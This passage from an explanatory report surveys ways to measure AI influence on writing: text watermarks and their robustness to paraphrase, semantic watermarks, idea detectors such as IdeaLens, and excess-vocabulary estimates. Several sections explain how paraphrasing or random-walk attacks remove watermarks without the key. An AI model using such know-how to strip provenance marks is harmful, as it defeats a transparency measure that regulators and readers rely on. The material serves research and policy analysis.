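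If someone reads the passage and then makes the same argument from memory in their own words, the expected green share is 25% and the expected z is 0.

| Text | Green share | Expected z, 200 tokens | Expected z, 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 50% | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Rewritten, 30% of patterns intact | 32.5% | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Written afresh from memory | 25% | 0 | 0 |

If *f* is the share of patterns that survive, the expected score in this example is

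z ≈ 0.58 × f × √T.

Longer text makes the watermark easier to detect only if some of the pattern survives the rewriting. The expected score reaches 4 at about 530 tokens when f = 0.3 and at about 4,800 tokens when f = 0.1. When f = 0, it doesn't reach 4 at any length.

A real retelling will include a few remembered phrases, so *f* may be slightly above zero. But any watermark found this way would be evidence only of remembered wording. Someone who has thoroughly absorbed an argument may remember less of its wording than someone who only partly understands it, so the watermark could be weakest in the writing of the people whose thinking changed most.

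### Tests of human and machine paraphrase

The best-known tests are in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrote watermarked passages in full. The detector's AUROC was above 0.999 before rewriting. Afterwards it was still above 0.85 for 200-token passages and above 0.9 for 600-token passages.

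Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked passages to remove the watermark, while keeping the meaning and length. The best performers could win $100 gift certificates. The students weakened the watermark more than the machines did, but on average the detector still found it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The watermark survives because paraphrasers reuse fragments of the original, including long words that consist of several tokens.

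These results are good evidence about close paraphrase. They do not apply to a resident who reads a chatbot's answer and writes to a newspaper a few days later, because the students' task was to reproduce given passages. Her letter may also be shorter than 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words.

Later tests look more discouraging. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a single machine paraphrase cut the detection rate to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another, while the detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark. That scheme relies partly on how the model routes tokens internally, so it may be more fragile than a plain green list. The paraphrases left the content largely intact. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1, they scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers by the model to the same prompt scored only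 0.13 against each other.

Part of the contrast with 2023 comes from the choice of measure. An AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that flag too many unmarked texts to be useful. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to catching about 30% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which concerns watermarks for open-source models, reports AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87 after Dipper paraphrasing at two strengths, against 0.86 and 0.84 for the best earlier method. At those scores, a detector set to a 1% false positive rate could still miss most of the paraphrased texts.

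Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests showed editing can weaken ChatGPT's watermark too. *CORE-BREW* (2026) presents a watermark meant to survive moderate edits, but acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most watermarks placed in tokens, including its own.

A watermark can also appear in text whose content came from a person. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines existing documents reworded by a watermarked model. For open-ended text such as Wikipedia articles and books, the watermark was highly detectable and the reworded text stayed faithful to the original. If a historian had a chatbot reword her chapter, the chapter could therefore carry an AI watermark even though the argument was entirely her own.

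### Watermarks at the level of sentence meaning

Paraphrasing changes words but keeps meaning, so several researchers have tried to put the watermark in the meaning. SemStamp, by Abe Hou and colleagues, does this one sentence at a time. A separate model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A key and the previous sentence determine how the space of possible embeddings is divided into accepted and rejected regions. The language model drafts the next sentence repeatedly until a draft's embedding falls in an accepted region. A 2024 successor, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around clusters of related sentences.

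The detector counts sentences in accepted regions and can apply the same formula for z. Suppose that a quarter of the space is accepted and that 16 of 20 sentences still land in accepted regions after a paraphrase. We would expect 5 by chance, so z is about 5.7, even if the paraphrase changed almost every word. This is an improvement over a green list, but it gives the detector fewer observations. A 200-token passage might contain only 10 sentences, in which case z can be at most about 5.5.

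Rewriting one sentence at a time is also the easier test. A writer who reworks a whole passage merges, splits and reorders sentences, so the detector no longer has the original units to check. *AliMark* (2026), a sentence-level scheme, is tested against both paraphrasers that work sentence by sentence and those that restructure a text. *SemField* (2026) calls end-to-end rewriting, which preserves only the overall meaning of a document, "a true test of a semantic watermark".

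Even a scheme that passed this test would not identify an AI argument wherever it appeared. The argument that a charge on cars is unfair to low-paid drivers can be made with the example of a cleaner who starts work at 5 a.m. or with a table of household incomes. The sentences in these two versions have different embeddings, and the key assigns their regions at random, so some versions of the argument fall in accepted regions and others do not. If a resident heard the argument from a chatbot but chose her own examples, her sentences would fall in accepted regions about as often as anyone else's.

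Watermarking the arguments themselves would be much harder to justify. A watermark uses a random key to choose between options, so the options must be roughly interchangeable if the user is to lose nothing. Two synonyms usually are, and so are many pairs of sentences, but two arguments often are not. If a secret key made a chatbot mention fairness and leave out air quality, the user would get worse advice, and the chatbot would be influencing public debate to make that influence measurable.

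### The impossibility result

A watermark may also have to survive someone who wants to get rid of it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the original prompt.
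- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can reach a wide range of other good responses.

Given these, an efficient attacker can almost always obtain a response that is at least as good and has no detectable watermark. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. This works because a watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small share of all good responses, leaving many unmarked ones to find. In experiments on three published schemes, Zhang and colleagues removed the watermark with a slight loss of quality. The average z for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6.

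The second assumption may fail for prompts that have very few good answers, but those prompts leave the model too little choice of words to embed a watermark. Zhang and colleagues also expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

The theorem concerns whether a text's quality survives the removal of its watermark, so it does not show that anyone can strip a watermark and keep the message, though it is often read that way. For an essay prompt, the attacker only needs another essay that would get the same grade, and that essay might argue the opposite. The paraphrase tests provide the evidence that content can survive while the watermark weakens. Weaker watermarks also remain useful despite the theorem, since they can still identify text that people paste without much editing, which may well be most of the AI text they paste.

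### What EU law requires of AI text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gave systems already on the market a short grace period. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

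A code of practice sets out how providers can comply. Experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act also applies to providers who don't sign.

The Act separately requires whoever publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and a publisher or editorial office takes responsibility for it. An EU newspaper that ran a column like Druckenmiller's after a proper edit would probably not have to label it, although the chatbot's provider would still have had to mark its output. Neither duty covers a person who takes an argument from a chatbot and writes her own text.

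### Counting watermarks in a collection of texts

Text has a watermark only if the provider added one. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models everywhere. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark ChatGPT text for users in the EU. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that developers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but that it is off by default. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't have to use a watermark.

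Researchers also face restricted access to the detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector open only to eligible organisations, including regulators, media and independent researchers, and to some businesses checking their own output. OpenAI is starting with approved researchers and expert organisations. A study of all AI text would need access to every provider's detector, because a test for Claude's pattern cannot detect ChatGPT's. Even with full access, very short passages may not give a reliable signal, as Anthropic acknowledges, and many comments in political arguments are short.

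The share of texts with a detectable watermark is therefore the product of three quantities:

detectable share = share with AI wording × share of those from marking systems × share of watermarks that survive.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 articles have AI wording, 60% of the 300 come from systems that add watermarks, and half of those watermarks survive editing. A researcher with every detector would find 90 articles, or 9%, when the true share is 30%. If the share from systems that add watermarks then rose from 60% to 90% because more providers complied with the law, the count would rise to 135 with no change in how people write. A graph of watermarked text across the second half of 2026 would show similar growth whether or not AI use increased. Comparing European with American newspapers has the same problem, because ChatGPT's default differs between the two regions.

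Detecting a watermark reveals little about where a text's ideas came from. Anthropic warns that its watermark can appear on text whose ideas Claude did not supply, because people also use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a release itself and uses Claude only to tidy it. OpenAI cautions that a watermark does not show how much human judgement or creativity went into a text, and that text without one was not necessarily written by a human.

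Even if all AI text carried a watermark that rewriting could not remove, detecting it would not measure AI's effect on people's views. If Ana and Ben both pasted the chatbot's case for the car charge into letters to the council, the detector would correctly find a watermark in both letters, even though the chatbot had changed only Ben's view.

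## Judging whether a document's ideas came from AI

Text detectors and watermarks depend on wording. An idea detector tries to judge only a document's ideas, regardless of how they are worded. The idea detectors published in October and November 2026 partly answer the objection to text detectors. They can often recognise a human idea in AI prose, and in one small set of stories the better ones recognised most AI ideas in human prose. They still cannot establish where an idea came from, because an idea can resemble AI output without having come from AI.

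### Scoring content and expression separately

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) took an early step toward this with a benchmark called HART. Its texts fall into four equal groups: human originals, human texts that a model polished or restructured, texts that a model wrote from titles or prompts, and AI texts that models, commercial tools or human editors reworded to seem more human. The relevant task here, level-2 detection, is to identify the last two groups, which have AI content, whether or not someone has disguised the wording.

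The method first has GPT-4o simplify each text while keeping its meaning. For example, a short tale about a woman who finds a lost puppy, reads its collar tag and takes it home becomes one plain sentence. Fast-DetectGPT then scores both the simplified version and the original. The simplified version's score mainly reflects content, since GPT-4o has replaced most of the wording. A small classifier combines the two scores into a verdict.

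On the English texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.711 when it scored only the originals, 0.798 when it scored only the simplified versions, and 0.855 with both scores. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of AI content it caught rose from 47% to 59%. Content clearly contains usable evidence, but the combined method still missed about two in five of the texts with AI content. The disguised texts were also rewrites of AI prose, and a rewrite can preserve more of the original than its ideas.

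The content score measures how predictable the simplified text is to a language model, so a person with an obvious idea will tend to score like a model with the same idea. This weakness also matters for every later method.

### How IdeaLens works

IdeaLens, the detector by Rajendhran and colleagues, learns the difference between AI and human ideas from examples. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words, in eight formats such as news articles, personal blogs and reviews. They kept only documents that Pangram had labelled entirely human or entirely AI.
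2. A language model reduced each document to an outline. Every item in it has a discourse role, such as evidence, rebuttal or recommendation, and a short description of what the document says at that point. The Druckenmiller column, for instance, has an outline of 17 items.
3. A model paraphrased the outlines, because an outline can copy phrases from its document and give away who worded it.
4. They trained a language model to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline, then set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of 80,000 human documents kept out of training.

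Suppose a resident writes, "My mum cleans offices from five in the morning, when there isn't a bus. Why should she pay to get to work?" The outline might record an illustration (the writer's mother starts work before public transport runs) and a claim (the charge is unfair to workers who have no alternative). It drops the resident's phrasing but keeps the mother and the missing bus. IdeaLens judges a new document from an outline like this one, without the paraphrasing step, at a cost of roughly two to six US cents.

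Paraphrasing removed most of the evidence in the wording. Pangram 4 rated 8.5% of the text in the original outlines of human documents as human, and 0.3% after paraphrasing. It could still partly distinguish the two groups of paraphrased outlines, with an AUROC of 0.733. Either some traces of human wording survived or Pangram responds to content as well as style. IdeaLens had an AUROC of 0.995 on the same outlines, so it must use much information that Pangram does not.

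Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a control model, ProseLens, with the same starting model, documents and labels, but on the full text instead of outlines. If the two models classify a document differently, the difference in input must be the reason. The comparison is valuable because Pangram's labels are about prose. They can serve as labels for ideas only because texts worded entirely by AI usually contain AI ideas, and texts worded by humans usually contain human ones. When someone retells a chatbot's argument in their own words, even an accurate prose label is wrong about the ideas, and IdeaLens is trained to classify an AI idea as human.

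### AI documents written from human plans

IdeaShift tests how IdeaLens responds as a person contributes more of the content. Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human documents and had models write new versions from six prompts, each revealing more of the original than the last. Because a model wrote all of the prose, a text detector should flag every version, while an idea detector should flag fewer as the human plan gets more detailed.

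| What the model received | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by ProseLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document type and subject | 94.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Also the central themes | 86.1% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Also the order of discourse roles | 78.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with orders to add nothing | 6.8% | 86.5% | 92.4% |

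The length of the prompt does not explain the fall. When the plans came from AI documents instead, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level.

The sharpest drop comes when the model first receives the particular points of the original. Knowing its themes made little difference, even though versions written from themes already loosely matched 83% of the original's points. A writer who gives a chatbot a thesis and some themes and lets it fill in the particulars can therefore expect an AI verdict. That verdict is reasonable as a judgment of who supplied the supporting material, but it does not show that the thesis was not the writer's own.

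The 6.8% figure comes from a rather favourable test, because the prompt contained the same kind of outline that IdeaLens reads. The test therefore partly measures whether an outline stays the same when it is turned into prose and back. Other researchers' datasets avoid this problem. On ten of them, where a model had polished, paraphrased or rewritten a person's text, IdeaLens flagged 5.6% of documents on average, compared with 46.0% for ProseLens and 52.0% for Pangram 4. In one of the ten, models rewrote student essays while preserving their content, and IdeaLens flagged 2.6% of the results, compared with 94.3% for Pangram. For cases like these, IdeaLens would be far more useful than a text detector to an institution that allows AI help with wording but not with ideas.

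### Human stories written from AI outlines

Rajendhran and colleagues tested the opposite combination, AI ideas in human prose, on TwiceTold, their dataset of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the original stories, about 500 words each, from one-line genre prompts. The human versions averaged 837 words and kept 94% of the outlined points. About a fifth of the points in the human versions were new.

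| Detector | AI originals flagged | Human retellings flagged | Ordinary human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens, reading outlines | 96% | 68% | 0.6% |
| IdeaLens, reading full text | 100% | 6% | 0.3% |
| ProseLens | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Pangram 4 | 100% | 8% | 0.3% |

The last column gives averages over 19 sets of human texts, which are needed to interpret the other columns. Desklib-academic, an open detector, flagged 84% of the retellings, more than IdeaLens did, but it also flagged 38.8% of ordinary human texts.

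IdeaLens caught 34 of the 50 retellings, while ProseLens, trained with the same labels, caught none. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for IdeaLens runs from 54% to 79%, but the difference between the two detectors is still good evidence that something recognisable about an AI story can survive complete rewording by a person.

The result depends heavily on the outline. Given the full stories instead, IdeaLens caught only 3 of the 50. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the full text exposes more of the details the human writers added. An outline omits many of these details, and what remains can vary each time a model extracts it. When they extracted outlines five times for the same document, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only 52.5% of those near the threshold. A much smaller version of IdeaLens also did worse, catching only 28%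 of the retellings.

The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed generally followed their outlines but added events or details about the imagined world, and 12 of them had speculative or fantasy elements. Labeling some of these stories "human" is defensible, because the writers had contributed ideas of their own. But these misses also suggest that adding a few inventions to a borrowed plot can be enough to hide where the plot came from.

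### Asking a frontier model who had the ideas

A month after IdeaLens, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models with no special training for the task in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Each model received one document at a time, without web access or examples. It had to list its evidence with quotations, then estimate separately what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from AI. An estimate of at least 0.5 counted as an AI verdict.

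| Judge of ideas | TwiceTold retellings judged AI | Fully human texts judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 0.0% |
| IdeaLens | 68% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 0.4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both correctly judged the prose of all 50 stories to be human, but Fable judged the ideas to be AI in 49 of them and Gemini in only 15. The models evidently judge ideas separately from prose, but they disagree widely about the ideas. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a column's ideas came from AI could get opposite answers from two leading models. With a sample of 50, Fable's true rate on similar stories could be about 90%.

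The gap may close quickly. Averaged over the four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose, GPT-4o identified the source of the ideas with 54% accuracy in 2024, and GPT-5.2 reached 80% in 2025. Fable 5.2 now scores 97%, compared with 86% for IdeaLens on the same 860 documents.

These models have the advantage of giving reasons, which a person could check or dispute. Asking for reasons also improved the verdicts, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on human ideas in AI prose by more than 10 percentage points. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, Opus changed at most four of its verdicts on ideas and at most four on prose, no more than when they reran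 the same prompt.

### Removing style from peer reviews

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, from a different research group, tests detection on peer reviews rather than fiction. Its dataset, InsightTrace, is based on 12,660 pre-2022 human reviews of 4,057 scientific papers. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 paraphrased the reviews, expanded their criticisms into longer reviews, or reviewed the papers from scratch. The detector must classify the insight in each sentence as human, AI or a hybrid of the two.

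On the original sentences, the best detectors reached an F1 of about 90%. To test how much of that came from style, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the model-written test sentences in two rounds. The first removed features such as hedges, emphatic adjectives and first-person phrases, and the second reduced each sentence to a plain statement of its main point. After the second round, F1 fell to about 60%. A detector that always answered "human" would score about 40% on the GPT-4o portion of the data.

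The same paper proposes a detector, InsightShield, to reduce this dependence on style. In the first of two training stages, the researchers train one classifier to identify who contributed the insight and another to identify who worded the sentence. The wording classifier was about 96% accurate, which suggests that the model's internal representation contained plenty of information about wording. In the second stage, they freeze both classifiers and train a new layer that pushes their answers towards random guessing, while a third classifier learns to identify the contributor from the remaining information. InsightShield scored between 92% and 94% on raw sentences and between 66% and 68% on the plainest ones.

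Those last figures could be too high or too low as estimates of how well detectors can tell human and AI ideas apart by content alone. GPT-4o left sentences from the human reviews unchanged, so a detector could still recognise many human insights by their wording. But the second rewrite removed recommendations, comparisons and references to particular sections or tables, which are arguably part of the idea, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect lost content. The experiment is good evidence that high scores on raw text depend heavily on style. It does not measure how well detectors identify AI insights that a person has put into words, because the dataset contains none.

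### Signs of AI ideas in an argument

Rajendhran and colleagues looked for features that predict how IdeaLens scores individual outline items. The order of the points mattered little, and IdeaLens had an AUROC of 0.993 even on outlines with their items shuffled. Its AUROC was only 0.601 when it was given just the discourse roles. Its scores depended mostly on the content of the points, and the features it responded to fall into a few broad groups.

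Together with the findings on peer reviews, they suggest four candidate signs of an AI argument. The letters quoted here are invented.

| Sign | A letter that has it | A letter that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable detail | "The charge will affect residents, businesses and visitors alike." | "The last bus to Millfield leaves at 6.10, before my shift ends." |
| Overextended claims | "This will transform the town centre for generations." | "Weekday traffic should fall if the council's count is right." |
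| Missing costs | "Everyone gains from cleaner air and quieter streets." | "I support the charge, though it will cost my brother £40 a month." |
| Little outside knowledge | Repeats points from the council's leaflet | Recalls what happened when the council closed the high street in 1998 |

Two real reviews illustrate the first sign. A human review of a camera mentions that the battery hatch can't be reached when the camera is on a tripod, while an AI review of a speaker praises its "premium audio fidelity". The tripod problem could change a buyer's mind, but the praise would fit almost any speaker. StoryScope, a study of AI fiction by Jenna Russell and colleagues, had already noted this kind of vagueness in stories. Terms that sound specific can also be vague. Another AI text recommends "Agile methodologies" for technical obstacles without telling the reader what to do.

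These features describe what IdeaLens associates with AI, which is not quite the same as what AI ideas are like. Of the 79 proposed features, 64 predicted IdeaLens's scores in the expected direction on new items, which confirms the description of IdeaLens. If Pangram's labels are misleading about the ideas in some kind of document, the features will be misleading there too.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* has more direct evidence for the fourth sign, because the researchers know which reviews a model wrote from scratch. GPT-4o sorted the insights by where each could have come from.

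| Source of the insight | AI insights | Human insights |
|---|---|---|
| Generic to the field, possible without reading the paper | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Already stated in the paper | 38.6% | 21.9% |
| Inferred from the paper's evidence | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Knowledge from outside the paper | 2.7% | 28.0% |
| Judgement based on experience | 11.1% | 28.9% |

The presence of outside knowledge is much stronger evidence than its absence. An insight that uses it is about ten times as likely in the human group as in the AI group (28.0 / 2.7). An insight that lacks it is only about 1.35 times as likely in the AI group (97.3 / 72.0), which is almost no use for judging a single insight. Ten such insights in a row would raise the ratio to about 20 if they were independent, but they aren't, because some reviewers rarely draw on outside literature and others do so all the time.

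Another test in the same study casts doubt on the first sign. The researchers moved each criticism to an unrelated paper and had language models judge whether it still applied. They judged that it did for 24.0% of AI criticisms and 21.5% of human ones, a small difference. So when GPT-4o labelled far more AI insights as generic, it may have been responding to how general they sounded. At the least, two plausible ways of measuring interchangeable detail give very different results.

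The signs may also become less reliable as models improve. Two of the three models in InsightTrace date from 2025 or earlier, and all three received only a paper and a short request when they reviewed from scratch. A stronger model with web search could easily bring in outside knowledge. IdeaLens already does worse on newer models: it caught 97% of the AI stories in the StoryScope collection, which came from five models, but only 51% to 79% of stories from four models released after its training data ended. Pangram 4 did not lose accuracy on the newer stories.

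### From short stories to opinion pieces

The IdeaLens study and the frontier-model study both take their human-written texts with AI ideas from TwiceTold. These are all short stories based on plots by a single model, and the writers had complete outlines to follow. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that 50 such stories cannot show how well their detector generalises. The 68% and 98% figures therefore should not be read as estimates for opinion pages.

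A resident who consults a chatbot before writing to the council might use two of its six arguments and add an incident from her own street. If adding details helped the fantasy writers escape detection, it will probably help her too. Her letter is also likely to be shorter than the documents IdeaLens was trained on, and IdeaLens is somewhat worse at detecting AI ideas in texts under 500 words. But an argument about a local charge may have fewer possible versions than a story, which could make the chatbot's contribution easier to recognise. Finding out which effect is larger would require a test on opinion writing.

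Some tests outside fiction do involve mixed contributions. In one, a model wrote peer reviews from a reviewer's notes. IdeaLens gave these an average AI probability of 68.5%, compared with 77.1% for reviews that a model wrote without notes and 4.1% for human reviews that a model had polished. The order is sensible, but it is hard to say what the right number for the reviews written from notes would be. Another dataset contains papers that researchers wrote after carrying out projects a model had proposed. This is closer to the resident's case, since people did the writing. Rajendhran and colleagues treat the ideas in these papers as shared between person and model, so the papers do not provide a detection rate either.

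The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Seven of the eight IdeaLens authors also worked on the frontier-model study, which has a further co-author at Pangram. The IdeaLens team trained its models on Pangram's labels and received research credits from the company. Jenna Russell, one of the seven, is also an author of Pangram's technical report. None of this is hidden, and the IdeaLens results don't favor Pangram, which does badly whenever ideas and prose come from different sources. But the two studies share people, definitions and the crucial 50 stories, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two unrelated teams. The IdeaLens team has released its models and data, so others can check the results. HART and InsightTrace come from other groups and support the general point that content differs between human and AI texts, but neither includes text that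 a person wrote from scratch using AI ideas.

### Typical ideas and borrowed ideas

Even a thorough test on opinion writing would leave a more basic problem. Idea detectors respond to ideas that are typical of AI, meaning ones that models often produce when someone raises the topic. People usually want to know whether the writer borrowed the idea from a model.

Suppose one resident learns from a chatbot that the car charge would be hard on low-paid drivers, and another thinks of the same point independently. If their letters make the same points in the same order, they have the same outline, so any detector that scores outlines must give them the same score. No improvement to the detector could change this, because the letters differ only in how each resident came to the idea.

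How much the problem matters depends on how often people reach AI-typical arguments unaided. Imagine that 1,000 people write about the charge, and 200 of them took their argument from AI. Assume that a detector flags 68% of those 200, as IdeaLens did with the retold stories. In one scenario, the detector also flags 1% of the 800 who worked without AI. In another, 20% of the 800 arrive at the same generic argument by themselves, and the detector flags everyone in that 20%.

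| | 1% of unaided writers flagged | 20% of unaided writers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged writers who borrowed | 136 | 136 |
| Flagged writers who did not | 8 | 160 |
| All flagged writers | 144 | 296 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **94%** | **46%** |

The detector performs equally well on the borrowers in both versions, which differ in how original the unaided writers are. If it flags more than 17% of the unaided writers, most of its flags are wrong.

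The 20% figure is far above the 0.6% average that Rajendhran and colleagues measured on human texts, and may well be too pessimistic. But their average covers many subjects and genres, whereas the letters all answer one question with a limited number of obvious replies. The rate can be much higher in a narrow genre. IdeaLens flagged 2.6% of 504 expert reviews of research proposals at its usual threshold, and 12.1% when the researchers set a separate threshold for each document format. People also seem to have generic ideas quite often, since 18% of the insights in human reviews were generic to the field.

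The same uncertainty affects estimates for the whole group. In the second version, the detector flags 29.6% of the letters. A researcher who corrected that figure with the usual formula, but assumed a 1% false positive rate, would get

(0.296 − 0.01) / (0.68 − 0.01) = 43%,

more than twice the true share of 20%. With the correct rate of 20%, the formula gives the right answer. The researcher therefore needs to measure that rate among people who are known to have answered the same question without AI. One way is to invite a sample of residents to write their letters in a room without devices, although some may arrive with arguments they have already picked up from a chatbot. Letters from before 2022 about a similar proposal would avoid that difficulty, provided the debate itself has not changed since then.

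Unusual ideas can be better evidence of borrowing than typical ones. If a chatbot wrongly told residents that a neighbouring town had abandoned its own charge after six months, and forty letters repeated the claim, coincidence would be a poor explanation. A general idea detector isn't designed to find such cases, because it looks for what AI ideas have in common. Someone would have to compare the letters with what the chatbot said and check that the writers hadn't all read the mistake in the same newspaper.

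## Tracking AI-favoured words in writing and speech

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "showcase". Researchers can use the rise in these words' frequency to estimate how much AI wording a large collection of texts contains, without classifying each text. They can also check whether people have picked up a model's vocabulary by tracking the same words in unscripted speech, where speakers can't paste in AI text.

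### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts with those expected from earlier years, as studies of excess mortality do with deaths in a pandemic. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

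*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) extends each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, then subtracts the expected share of abstracts containing the word from the actual share. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so if AI explains the excess, at least 4.5% of abstracts had AI help. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected but too rare to raise the estimate much by itself. The preprint therefore counts abstracts containing any of 222 rarer words, which gives a gap of 11.1 points. The same count for ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gives 11.0 points.

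The type of words that became more common in 2024 is good evidence that AI caused the increase. They were nearly all style words, such as "notably" and "intricate", which fit a paper on any subject. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, the words that surged were nearly all about content, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir".

The gap understates AI use, because some AI-assisted texts don't contain the word and some would have contained it anyway. The formula that corrects for detector errors also works here, with the word as a very crude detector:

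β = (q − h) / (a − h),

where β is the share of texts that had AI assistance, *q* the share that contain the marker word, *h* the share expected to contain it without AI (the false positive rate) and *a* the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it (the detection rate).

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses the word "these" as an example. In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%. The share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these", *a*, is unknown but can't exceed 1, so the share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted, β, is at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If *a* were only 60%, β would be 0.17 / 0.27, or 63%. To narrow this range, Holzwarth and colleagues look for a set of marker words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, which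 brings *a* close to 1. They estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers had AI assistance in December 2025.

The 89% includes any paper that had AI help with any part of it. If every author had a chatbot write one sentence in fifty, all papers would count as AI-assisted, even though people would have written 98% of the sentences. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections.

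The estimate also depends heavily on *h*, which is projected from 2018–2022 data. With one set of 251 words, 95% of full papers from 2025 contained a marker, and the published estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have contained one without AI. If people had started using these words more in their own writing, so that the correct figure was 90%, the estimate would fall to (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points in simulated texts, but that test did not require projecting human word use several years ahead. They acknowledge that people may copy AI vocabulary or deliberately avoid it, and expect both effects to be small compared with direct AI editing.

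### Mixture estimates

A mixture estimate measures *a* instead of assuming it is close to 1. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed the method for peer reviews at AI conferences in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. They gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive, had it write reviews, and compared its word use with that of human reviews. They then estimated which blend of the two would best reproduce the reviews under study.

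*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) sets out a version for sentences. For each word, the researchers calculate the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it. From these shares they get two probabilities for any sentence *x*: P(x) if a human wrote it and Q(x) if a model did. The estimated AI share is the value of α that maximises

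Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences. No step requires a decision about who wrote a particular sentence.

With a single marker word, the calculation reduces to the earlier formula. Suppose the word appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of AI sentences and 5% of the sentences under study. Then α is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.12 − 0.02), or 30%. If the researchers had used a different prompt and the model had used the word in only 8% of its sentences, their estimate for the same texts would have been 50%.

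Published estimates show this sensitivity. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, in which Liang and colleagues estimated 18% and Geng and Trotta estimated 35%. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) cites a prediction error below 3.5% in earlier test cases. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the error could be much larger if scientists use different models or prompts from those the researchers tested.

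The human baseline can also be wrong. If scientists in one country already used "crucial" unusually often in 2019, a worldwide baseline would make them look like heavy AI users. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by comparing a pooled baseline with separate ones for each country and field. It also runs the estimate on papers from 2021, where the result should be close to zero.

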